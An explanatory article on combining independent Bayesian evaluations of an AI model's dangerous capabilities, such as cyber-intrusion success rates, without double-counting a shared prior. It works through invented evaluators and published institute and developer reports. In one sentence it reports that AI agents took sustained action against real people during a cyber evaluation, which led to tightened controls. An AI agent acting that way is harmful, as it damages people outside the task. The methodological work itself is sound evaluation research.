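# Pooling Independent Evaluations of One AI Model's Dangerous Capabilities Without Counting Prior Assumptions Twice

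## Why separate evaluations of one model are hard to add up

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause serious harm. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety, capabilities and risks. Dangerous-capability evaluations cover a narrower range, which in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy.

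Several organisations often test the same model, each with its own tasks and its own way of turning results into an estimate. Whoever has to decide what to do about the model then has several estimates of what looks like one quantity, and wants to combine them into a single better one. Bayesian methods for combining separate analyses include Markov melding and product-of-experts pooling. The main difficulty is that every Bayesian estimate combines test results with an assumption the analyst made beforehand, so carelessly combining five estimates can count the same assumption five times.

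### Why several organisations test the same model

Developers who test their own models usually have the fullest access to them, but they also have products to release. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, argues in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that outside evaluators can check a company's claims without its conflict of interest, which can also affect the choice of which risks to examine. They may also find capabilities that the developer missed, and state evaluators can bring national-security expertise.

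Developers give overlapping reasons for using outside evaluations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside assessment protects against blind spots and self-confirmation, and describes independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says external evaluators can also help confirm that a developer's internal tests effectively measure the relevant capabilities.

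In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and colleagues counted 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

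These organisations do not all work under the same conditions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Evaluators can also differ in elicitation (the prompts, tools, attempts and effort they use to draw out a model's best performance), which changes the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British test of computer-intrusion skills in which a tenfold increase in the budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. A second, independent evaluation is still worth having, but these differences make its results hard to combine with those of the first.

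Pooling separate evaluations would be useful because each often includes only a few attempts. The AI Security Institute runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into over many steps. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second in 3 of 10. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on a harder range, Zero Energy, while an earlier one never did. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. We can conclude little from ten attempts unless the results are that one-sided. For 6 successes in 10 attempts, the standard exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%. Another organisation's attempts at comparable tasks could narrow that interval a lot, given a sound way to include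 them.

### What goes into one Bayesian estimate

A *prior* is the probability distribution an analyst assigns to an unknown quantity before using the test results. In *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, an invented politician, Michelle, has averaged about 45% support over 30 earlier polls. The prior for her current support therefore has a mean of 45%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

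The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed results, treated as a function of the unknown quantity. Suppose that 30 of 50 voters in a new poll support Michelle. That exact result has a probability of 0.115 if her true support is 60% and 0.042 if it is 50%. Based on the poll alone, 60% is the better explanation by a factor of nearly three.

The *posterior* is the distribution after the analyst has used the results. It is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

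p(φ | Y) ∝ p(φ) × p(Y | φ)

Here φ (phi) is the unknown quantity and Y is the data. Michelle's posterior has a mean of 50%, between the old polls' 45% and the new poll's 60%. The prior is one of the factors multiplied to get the posterior, so a reader who has only the posterior cannot tell how much of it came from the data.

Many AI evaluators do not use priors, at least explicitly. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes current practice as mostly reporting point estimates of aggregate performance, with no systematic account of uncertainty. But Pilditch, who works at the AI Security Institute, has also built a Bayesian tool, optstop, which is used to determine when an evaluation has gathered enough data. For pass-or-fail tasks, its default prior centres on a 50% success rate. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the same family of priors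 as the election example. Two organisations that ran the same tool with its default settings would start from the same prior without having discussed it.

### Submodels and the quantity they share

An evaluator's analysis can contain several unknowns, only one of which interests the other evaluators. Statisticians met this problem before AI evaluators did. Goudie, Presanis and colleagues (2016) discuss two sources of data on British lapwings in *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding*. One is a census-type count of the breeding population. The other is a record of individually marked birds, used to estimate how many survive each year.

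A *submodel* is one complete statistical model, with a shared quantity, private parameters and data. For example, the lapwing census submodel contains the birds' survival rate, their reproduction rate and the census counts. The submodel for the marked birds also contains the survival rate, along with the rate at which people recover marked birds.

The *link parameter*, usually written φ, is the unknown quantity that appears in every submodel. For the lapwings, it is the survival rate. Reproduction and recovery are private parameters because each belongs to only one submodel.

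*Conditional independence* means that, once the link parameter is known, one set of results says nothing more about another. Take two people in separate rooms who toss the same bent coin. If the coin's bias is unknown, nine heads in ten tosses in one room is a good reason to expect heads in the other. Tell everyone the exact bias and that reason disappears, since the first room's tosses have nothing further to add. In symbols, for two datasets:

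p(Y₁, Y₂ | φ) = p(Y₁ | φ) × p(Y₂ | φ)

This equation lets an analyst multiply likelihoods from separate sources. Goudie and colleagues assume it holds when they build their joint model. An analyst cannot check this assumption from two published posteriors for φ alone.

### Two invented evaluators, A and B

All the numbers in this example are invented. Let φ be a model's success rate per attempt on a defined class of multi-step computer-intrusion tasks. Evaluators A and B test the model on different tasks from that class, and each treats its attempts as independent, with the same chance of success. This is a simplification because, as Pilditch points out, real evaluation data are nested, with repeated attempts inside items and items inside tasks, and performance varies from task to task.

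Both evaluators describe their initial opinion with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown proportion. It has two positive settings, α and β, and its density at φ is proportional to

φ^(α−1) × (1−φ)^(β−1)

The Beta(α, β) distribution has mean α/(α+β) and variance αβ/[(α+β)²(α+β+1)]. Beta(1,1) is flat, meaning that every success rate is equally plausible. For a fixed mean, larger values of α and β give a narrower distribution.

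Evaluators A and B both expect the model to be fairly bad at breaking into computers. They start from the same prior, Beta(2,8), which has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Under this prior, there is about a 2% chance that the model succeeds more than half the time.

Then A's tests give 12 successes in 20 attempts, and B's give 9 in 15. For A, the likelihood is proportional to φ¹²(1−φ)⁸ and the prior to φ(1−φ)⁷. Their product, φ¹³(1−φ)¹⁵, has the shape of a Beta(14,16) distribution. The textbook's general rule, from *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, adds successes to the first setting and failures to the second, so y successes in n attempts turn Beta(α, β) into Beta(α+y, β+n−y). For B, the rule gives Beta(11,14).

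| Evaluator | Prior | Result | Observed rate | Posterior | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(2,8) | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | Beta(14,16) | 0.467 | 0.090 |
| B | Beta(2,8) | 9 of 15 | 0.60 | Beta(11,14) | 0.440 | 0.097 |

Both evaluators saw the model succeed in 60% of its attempts, but both arrive at a posterior mean below 50%. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed success rate, and the Beta(2,8) prior weighs as much as ten attempts. The prior therefore has a third of the weight in A's mean (10 parts in 30) and two fifths in B's (10 in 25). B's mean is lower than A's only because B ran fewer attempts, so the shared prior pulled it further from the observed rate.

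The effect can be much larger. In one of the textbook's examples, analysts share an optimistic prior (mean 0.93) about the proportion of films that pass a certain test. Two of them each find that about 46% of their films pass. The one who looked at 13 films ends with a posterior mean of 0.71, and the one who looked at 99 ends with 0.53. A reader who saw only the two posterior means might well conclude that the two sets of films differed.

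### Using both results

How can someone use both A's and B's results while counting their common prior only once?

Multiplying the two posteriors counts the prior twice, even though multiplication is how Bayesian analysis usually combines evidence. Each posterior is already prior times likelihood, so the product contains both likelihoods and two copies of the prior. The opinion that φ is probably near 0.2 gets double weight, although nobody gathered any new evidence for it. In this example, the mistake makes a dangerous capability look smaller than it should.

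Averaging the two distributions avoids the multiplication but fails in another way. An equal mixture of Beta(14,16) and Beta(11,14) is slightly wider than Beta(14,16) alone, so B's fifteen extra attempts would leave a reader less certain than A was, even though B observed the same success rate.

With raw counts and a model this simple, an analyst could discard both posteriors and start again from all 35 attempts. This may not be possible in real cases. Goudie and colleagues warn that one large joint model of several sources can be hard to compute or even infeasible. Confidentiality may also prevent teams from sharing raw results. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the outputs of its unreleased models count as confidential information. A useful method therefore has to combine analyses that separate teams have already built.

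The answer may not hold if the evaluators also share tasks, methods or errors, and this problem may matter more in practice. A and B used different tasks, which makes conditional independence believable but does not guarantee it. If B had reused some of A's results, part of the evidence would be counted twice, much as the prior is, and the published posteriors would not show it. If A and B both gave the model too small a budget, both would underestimate φ, and pooling them would produce a more confident underestimate. This is a realistic worry because, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, most AI risk evaluations are biased toward underestimating worst-case risks.

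Statisticians developed the tools for these questions in other fields. Goudie and colleagues demonstrated Markov melding on the lapwings and on estimates of the severity of the A/H1N1 influenza pandemic. *Chained Markov melding using divide and conquer sequential Monte Carlo* (Liu and Goudie, 2026) names population models in ecology and the modelling of infectious diseases as areas that have adopted the method. There appears to be no published application to dangerous-capability evaluations. The method's implications for A and B therefore come from general formulas, with no record yet of how it performs on real evaluations.

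Goudie and colleagues caution that melding can mislead when the priors, submodels or data strongly conflict, and they advise resolving such conflicts before combining anything. Applying melding to AI evaluation adds a difficulty that was mostly absent from their lapwing example, where a bird's chance of surviving the year did not depend on who counted the birds. A model's measured success rate at computer intrusion depends on the evaluator's tasks, tools and budget, so A and B would first have to establish that they are estimating the same φ.

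## Choosing a quantity that all the evaluators measure

Each evaluator supplies a function of φ, and the analyst pools the evaluations by multiplying these functions together at every value of φ. The arithmetic works even if φ means different things in different analyses. One evaluator's φ of 0.6 might be the chance of solving a new hacking task, while another's is the share of a single attack that the model completed, and the mismatch wouldn't show in the result. So the evaluators have to agree on a definition of the link parameter φ, in words, before the analyst multiplies their functions.

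A usable definition of φ, the quantity that all the evaluators measure, specifies the model version, the tasks, what counts as success and the conditions of each attempt. "Success rate at computer intrusion", for example, is too vague. Evaluators already publish several kinds of quantity that could be φ, and some are much easier to share than others.

### Success on these tasks, or on tasks like them

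The most obvious candidate is the success rate on a fixed list of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), publication AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this *benchmark accuracy* and distinguishes it from *generalized accuracy*, the success rate over all potential tasks similar to the ones on the list. Evaluators often report a single percentage without making clear which of the two they mean to estimate.

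An invented example shows how much the two can differ. One evaluator writes ten intrusion tasks and gives a model ten attempts at each. The model solves six of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four, for 60 successes in 100 attempts. A second evaluator draws 100 different tasks from a large collection, allows one attempt at each, and also records 60 successes, so both report a 60% success rate.

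If φ is the success rate on the first evaluator's ten tasks, the first evaluator knows it almost exactly, and the second, who never ran those tasks, has no direct evidence about it. If φ is the success rate over the whole class of tasks, the second evaluator knows more. The second evaluator's 60 successes in 100 give an exact 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. The first evaluator has in effect only 6 successes in 10, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%, because repeating a task that the model always solves gives no information about other tasks. An analyst who used the same binomial formula for both sets of 100 attempts would give the first evaluator about ten times too much weight.

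Real benchmarks behave similarly. In *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. Averages also hide how successes are distributed across questions and repeated attempts. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of questions, one about small tables and one about logical validity. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when answering the same question repeatedly, but their results varied more from one question to another.

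To pool benchmark accuracy, evaluators would all have to run the same tasks and publish the exact tasks and versions, the scoring rule, and the number of successes and attempts on each task. Evaluators whose tasks differ could pool generalized accuracy instead. They would have to publish the same counts for each task and explain how they chose their tasks and from what population. That explanation is hard to give because nobody has a list of all realistic network attacks to sample from at random.

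### An ability behind the scores

Evaluators can also move φ one step back, from the success rate to an ability that produces it. *Item response* models, which come from the testing of people, do this by giving every task a difficulty:

logit(pᵢ) = θ − dᵢ

Here pᵢ is the model's chance of solving task i, dᵢ is the task's difficulty and θ is the model's ability. The logit of p is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), and is zero when p is 50%. Results on easy and hard tasks can then both be used to estimate the same θ.

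The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to θ and to every difficulty leaves all the predicted success rates unchanged. Two evaluators who each fit such a model to their own tasks therefore get abilities on different scales. To align the scales, they need either shared tasks or other AI models that both have tested. Their reports would have to include the task difficulties, with uncertainty, and the results for those reference models.

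Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sets the scale of its index by fixing an old model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, at 130 points. Mythos 5.1 scores 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. Anthropic adapted the index from one by the research group Epoch AI but uses internal benchmark results, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic's own earlier scores also shift slightly each time it refits the index.

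It is also unclear what ability θ measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the capabilities researchers extract from benchmark scores with standard latent factor models are largely proxies for model size. A quantity labelled "cyber ability" could have the same defect.

A hierarchical model connects individual runs to an ability through the levels in between. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework of this kind from the AI Security Institute. Repeated runs belong to a task, tasks belong to a domain such as coding, and the domains vary around an overall level. Information passes between the levels, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. Their first worked example uses only the upper levels, with one run per question:

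Correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

logit(pⱼ) = domainⱼ

domainⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ_domain)

μ = μ_overall + σ_overall × z

The first line models the number of correct answers in domain j as the result of nⱼ attempts with success rate pⱼ. The next two put that rate on the logit scale and let it vary around μ across domains, and the last relates μ to an overall ability, μ_overall. Both μ_overall and the auxiliary variable z have a Normal(0,1) prior. The two σ parameters, which set the amount of variation, have priors that favour small values. On the success-rate scale, the prior on μ_overall is centred on 50% and puts 95% of its probability between about 12% and 88%.

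Luettgau and colleagues fitted this statistical model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rate was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The overall estimate was about two thirds, midway between them. A plain average over all the questions is also defensible, but it comes to about 78%, more than ten points higher, because there were over five times as many reasoning questions.

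μ_overall is therefore an attractive choice for φ, but it is an average over whichever domains a team chose. A team that evaluates coding, reasoning and biology estimates a different average from one that evaluates only coding and reasoning. Two reports share a φ only if they cover the same domains, or if both teams accept their domains as samples from one larger set. Each team would then have to publish its full posterior for μ_overall and the prior behind it.

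### Time horizons and thresholds

A *time horizon* expresses ability in human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. One common way to write it is

logit(p(t)) = β × (log h − log t)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Hours mean the same thing to everybody, so two evaluators could in principle share h without sharing any tasks. The catch is that they must also measure human time in the same way.

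Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, shows the appeal and the difficulty of using human solution times. Each challenge lists the time that the first human team took to solve it in competition. When the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) tested five AI models on the set in 2024, none solved any of the sixteen challenges whose first solution had taken more than 75 minutes. But in their report on those tests, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn that team sizes varied between competitions and that the times may not be comparable. The fastest team's time is also a poor guide to how long an ordinary professional would need. A poolable report would give the human time for every task, who supplied it, the model's result on each task, and the joint posterior for h and β.

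The worst candidate for φ is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model has crossed the threshold, though decision-makers often want one. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a danger threshold of 25% correct answers and point out that hardly anyone would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. A yes-or-no verdict puts those two scores in opposite categories, and it puts 25.1% in the same category as 75%.

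Asking for a probability does not fully solve the problem, because nobody can recover the evidence from the prior and posterior probabilities of being above the threshold alone. With the threshold at φ = 0.5, evaluator A's tests raise its probability that the model is above it from 2% to 36%, which multiplies the odds by about 28. The same results would take an analyst with a flat prior from 50% to 81%, which multiplies the odds by only about 4. The two factors differ because the apparent strength of the evidence depends on how each prior spreads its probability on either side of the threshold. A verdict becomes usable only if the evaluator also publishes the threshold as a value of φ, the full posterior and the prior. Others can then pool the continuous φ and work out the threshold probability afterwards.

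### Two institutes and OpenAI's o1

The tests of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024 came close to the situation of A and B. US AISI, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute, worked together but ran separate tests on the model before its release. The cyber results look like this:

| | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 public challenges (Cybench) | 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private |
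| Attempts per task | 10 | 10 |
| o1, tasks solved at least once | 45% | 79% at "technical non-expert" level, 36% at "apprentice" level |
| Best other model, same measure | 35% | 90% and 46% |
| o1, average success per attempt | 34.5% | No overall figure |

The conditions matched fairly well. Both institutes ran o1 as an agent on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, with similar tools. Both also adapted their software because this early version of o1 had trouble calling tools.

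US AISI calculated the standard error of its 34.5% from the variation between tasks and got 7.1 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as independent would have given about 2.4. US AISI was therefore estimating generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on new challenges like those in Cybench. UK AISI's percentages are for a different population of tasks, which its experts had sorted by difficulty, so the two sets of results have no common success rate.

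The chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts also differs from the chance of solving it on a given attempt. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Converting an average over many tasks from one measure to the other requires the results for each task, which US AISI published in full.

Even the 36% figure is uncertain. A summary in the technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, while the detailed results and US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give 36%. There were 13 such tasks, so a plain count could produce 31%, 38% or 46%, but not 36%, and reporting the raw counts would have resolved the discrepancy.

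A latent ability θ is more promising, because both institutes also tested o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the results for those models could be used to put both institutes' scores on a common scale. It is less certain that a single cyber ability underlies performance on both sets of tasks. On the US tasks, o1 did better than every other model tested, but it did worse than the best of them on the UK tasks. Its lead on the US tasks came from solving three extra challenges, all in cryptography. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they give some reason to doubt a single θ.

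The software tests by US AISI and UK AISI measured different quantities, so their similar results, 48% and 50%, do not show agreement. The US figure is the average improvement that o1 made to machine-learning models, on a scale where 100% is the most that humans achieved. The UK figure is the share of software engineering tasks that o1 completed.

### Kimi K3

By July 2026 the two bodies were publishing together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives one joint set of results for a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. These results count as a single submodel in pooling, even though two institutes signed the assessment.

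One test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model attacks in 32 steps. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. φ could therefore be the average share of steps completed, about 53%, or the share of attempts that finish the attack, 10%. The other test was ExploitBench, which asks a model to develop working attacks for a public set of 41 software flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, scored 24%. UK AISI and CAISI also place models on an ability scale in the style of item response theory, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Kimi K3's interval on that scale is wider than other models' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

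Evaluators could take their common φ from a public benchmark, but they would still have to pick one score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model captured an average of 9.62 of ExploitBench's 16 milestones, or 60%, in a single uninterrupted attempt. It reached the most serious milestone, running arbitrary code on the target, in 99 of 410 runs, or 24%. Those runs include a second condition, in which the software urged the model to keep trying if it stopped early and the average rose to 10.14 milestones.

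The security-testing company Irregular also evaluated Kimi K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model made progress on Irregular's FrontierCyber tasks but produced no verified solutions. Irregular's tasks and the institutes' come from different populations, so the evaluators can't estimate a shared success rate. But both also tested GLM-5.2, so they could define φ as the gap in ability between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on the logit scale, provided that this gap is about the same on both kinds of task. Pooling estimates of φ would require task-level results for both models from each evaluator.

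### External tests in Anthropic's system cards

For the Opus 5 system card, UK AISI tested an earlier snapshot of the model on three simulated networks, again with 100 million tokens per attempt. The snapshot completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23 at best. On Cooling Tower, an industrial control system, it captured three of five flags in its best attempts. UK AISI judged it about as capable as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly secured networks.

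In Anthropic's own tests, the final snapshot of Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 at developing exploits. On flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a full working exploit in 52.4% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Both assessments can be right, because getting through a badly defended network takes different skills from turning a browser crash into an attack. The AI Security Institute itself distinguishes specific cyber skills from the ability to sustain a long attack. The change of snapshot may also have contributed to the different results. Pooling these results as evidence about one "cyber capability" would hide a difference that matters to anyone deciding on safeguards.

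The completion rate on The Last Ones under a fixed token limit is the best-defined φ in any of these cases. A second organisation that ran the same snapshot on the same network could pool its results with the 8 in 10. But this φ describes only one network, and its designers deliberately included an attack path.

The Mythos 5.1 system card contains an assessment from METR, a research organisation, of whether the model could automate AI research and development. METR had ten business days of access and ran three sets of tests, covering open-ended research, a contest to train a small language model efficiently, and conceptual argument. It relied more heavily on information from Anthropic than on these tests, including scores on 212 benchmarks, so pooling its assessment with Anthropic's own analysis would count some of the evidence twice. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 is likely unable to fully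 and reliably automate frontier research projects that span several weeks. This conclusion is useful to a decision-maker, but it provides no quantity that could serve as φ. METR gave no probability for it, and nobody can reconstruct a likelihood from it. To make the conclusion poolable, METR would have to give a probability distribution for a measurable quantity, such as a time horizon for research tasks.

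### When the same name covers different tests

Two evaluators can agree on the tasks and still measure different quantities, because a score depends on the test conditions, including which checkpoint of the model was tested. The Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint that completed Cooling Tower was newer than the one in the AI Security Institute's previous reports, and the institute noted that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates.

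Safeguards can matter even more. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but on most interfaces, flagged requests to Fable 5.1 go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore treats Fable 5.1's cyber performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. An evaluator who tested the public product and one who tested the model without safeguards would measure very different values of φ for the same weights.

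Internet access is a less visible condition. According to OpenAI, UK AISI deliberately allowed it in its simulated networks so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. CyberScoop quoted the institute as calling internet access standard in its cyber testing. Irregular meant to keep its tests offline, but a configuration error let models reach the internet. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute later paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents took sustained action against real people during a test. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. An agent that can no longer download a tool may score lower with the same underlying skill, so results from July and November 2026 may not share a φ even for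 the same model on the same network.

The networks also change. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the institute's newer Zero Energy network has no planted attack path. Completing it is therefore a different achievement from completing The Last Ones.

Evaluators who cannot match their conditions can still keep a common φ by giving each submodel a private parameter for the difference. Luettgau and colleagues note that a model of this type can estimate the effects of testing conditions. In the simplest version, evaluator k's success rate pₖ follows

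logit(pₖ) = φ + δₖ

where φ is now the ability under agreed reference conditions, on the logit scale, and δₖ is the shift due to evaluator k's own setup. The price is precision. Suppose an evaluator measures a 60% success rate perfectly but knows δₖ only to within a standard deviation of 0.5. The success rate under the reference conditions could then easily be anywhere from 48% to 71%, and no number of further attempts under the same setup would narrow that range. Only runs under both sets of conditions, or good outside knowledge of their effect, would help.

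The simplest approach for the hypothetical evaluators A and B is to agree on everything in advance. They define φ as the chance that one named snapshot of the model succeeds in a single attempt at a new task from an agreed class, with its safeguards off and with agreed tools, token budget and internet access. Each attempt uses a different task, which A or B draws at random from that class. Both sets of results are then evidence about the same quantity, and the remaining obstacle to pooling them is the prior that both evaluators used.

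## Removing a prior that every evaluator used

An analyst who multiplies A's and B's posteriors can correct the double counting by dividing the product by their common prior, Beta(2,8), once.

The same reasoning works for any number of evaluators, M, with a common prior p(φ). The product of all M posteriors contains the prior M times:

∏ p(φ | Yₘ) ∝ p(φ)^M × ∏ p(Yₘ | φ)

If the datasets are conditionally independent given φ, a single analyst who held all the data would reach p(φ) × ∏ p(Yₘ | φ), which contains the prior only once. The other M−1 copies have to go:

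p(φ | Y₁, …, Y_M) ∝ ∏ p(φ | Yₘ) / p(φ)^(M−1)

This formula uses *prior removal*, which means dividing a posterior by its prior to leave only the evidence from the data. The analyst can think of the rule as removing the prior M times, then putting one copy back.

### The rule applied to A and B

A's posterior is proportional to φ¹³(1−φ)¹⁵ and B's to φ¹⁰(1−φ)¹³. Their product, φ²³(1−φ)²⁸, is a Beta(24,29) distribution. Dividing by the prior, φ(1−φ)⁷, leaves φ²²(1−φ)²¹, which is Beta(23,22). An analyst with the raw results would add 21 successes and 14 failures to the Beta(2,8) prior and also get Beta(23,22).

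| Invented example | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that φ exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Beta(14,16) | 0.467 | 0.090 | 36% |
| B alone | Beta(11,14) | 0.440 | 0.097 | 27% |
| Posteriors multiplied | Beta(24,29) | 0.453 | 0.068 | 24% |
| Prior divided out once | Beta(23,22) | 0.511 | 0.074 | 56% |

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if φ is more likely than not to exceed 0.5. The same test results require the safeguards under the correct calculation but not under the careless one. The careless calculation also understates the uncertainty about φ, because it counts the second copy of the prior as extra data.

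The prior pulled A's and B's means below the 60% that both evaluators observed. It has a third of the weight in A's mean and two fifths in B's, but only 10 parts in 45 in the pooled mean, which uses more data. The pooled mean is therefore closer to 60%, and higher than both A's and B's.

### Markov combination and its assumptions

Statisticians call the general form of this rule *Markov combination*. It goes back to Dawid and Lauritzen (1993), in *Hyper Markov Laws in the Statistical Analysis of Decomposable Graphical Models*. It joins whole submodels, including their private parameters, which Goudie and colleagues write as ψₘ:

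p_comb(φ, ψ₁, …, ψ_M, Y₁, …, Y_M) = ∏ pₘ(φ, ψₘ, Yₘ) / p(φ)^(M−1)

The formula requires every submodel to have the same *prior marginal*, meaning the prior on φ that the submodel implies, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Prior marginals can differ even when all the evaluators report using flat priors. Suppose one evaluator puts a flat prior on φ directly, while another puts independent flat priors on the success rates for two families of tasks and defines φ as their average. The second evaluator's prior on φ is then triangular, with a peak at 0.5, so the analyst would need to use Markov melding instead of the formula.

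Markov combination also assumes that the private parameters and data in A's submodel are independent of those in B's, given φ. If A and B use the same agent software and each has a private parameter for the software's effect, this assumption fails even though they ran different tasks.

Under these two conditions, the joint model preserves each submodel's prior and internal relationships, but the posteriors change, including those for private parameters. Suppose A's submodel has a parameter for how much A's small token budget reduced the AI model's performance. If B's results raise the estimate of φ, A's estimate of that reduction rises too.

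In *Combining Statistical Models*, Massa and Lauritzen consider separate laboratories that study related phenomena with their own methods. They show that Markov combination has the highest entropy of all joint distributions that preserve the original distributions. Roughly, it adds no connection between the laboratories beyond the variables they share. This makes it a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that the laboratories' errors are unconnected. When all the submodels share the same φ, the order of combination doesn't matter, so an analyst can add a third evaluator's report months after the first two. The order can matter if submodels A and B share one quantity while B and C share another.

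Massa and Lauritzen worked out their examples for normal distributions. *Markov Combinations of Discrete Statistical Models* (Marigliano and Riccomagno, 2025) extends the method to categorical variables, such as results recorded as pass, partial or fail.

### Yes-or-no reports

Sometimes the unknown has only two states: a model either has a certain capability or lacks it. The rule is then simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1−p). With prior odds o₀ and reported odds o₁, …, o_M,

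pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o_M) / o₀^(M−1)

Suppose the prior probability is 0.1, and two evaluators with independent evidence each report 0.5. The pooled probability is 0.9. Each evaluator found evidence strong enough to raise the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of nine, and applying that factor twice to the prior odds gives 9:1. Most people would probably guess 0.5, which is also the result of averaging the reports or multiplying their odds.

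Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the capability, and a test flags 90% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't. The test flags 90 capable models and 90 others, so a flagged model has a 50% chance of being capable. A second, independent test of the same quality, run on those 180 models, flags 81 of the capable ones and 9 of the others. A model flagged by both tests therefore has an 81 in 90, or 90%, chance of being capable. This result depends on the second test making its mistakes independently. If it wrongly flagged the same 90 models as the first, the chance would stay near 50%.

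The odds formula is unreliable when the yes-or-no question is a threshold on a continuous φ. A and B share a prior that gives φ a 2% chance of exceeding 0.5, and their posterior probabilities are 36% and 27%. The formula combines these into 91%, but the right answer is 56%. A's and B's results are independent given the exact value of φ, but not given only that φ is above 0.5. φ could then still be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so A's results remain informative about B's. This is another reason to pool the full distributions before applying a threshold.

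Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated bets on a yes-or-no question to measure how much a repeated prior slows the growth of a bettor's wealth. In each round the answer was "yes" with probability 0.3. Two sources received independent signals, with reliabilities between 0.55 and 0.95, and reported correctly calculated posteriors. A bettor then staked money according to the pooled probability, at odds that matched the prior. When the pooling rule divided out the repeated prior, the bettor's wealth grew by 0.358 bits per round, the best possible result (growth of one bit means wealth doubles). When it didn't, growth fell to 0.302 bits per round. After 100 rounds, this difference of 0.056 bits per round leaves a bettor who counts the prior twice with about a fiftieth of the wealth of one who counts it once.

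By Tammet and colleagues' own formula, the uncorrected pooled probabilities in this simulation are too low, although the paper describes them as systematically too high. At a prior of 0.3, the correction multiplies the odds by 7/3, so two reports of 0.5, for example, should combine to 0.7 rather than the uncorrected 0.5.

### How the error grows

Each additional evaluator adds another surplus copy of the prior. With Beta(2,8), each surplus copy has the same effect as eight invented attempts with one success. In the next table, every evaluator runs 20 independent attempts and sees 12 successes. The last two columns give the chance that φ exceeds 0.5.

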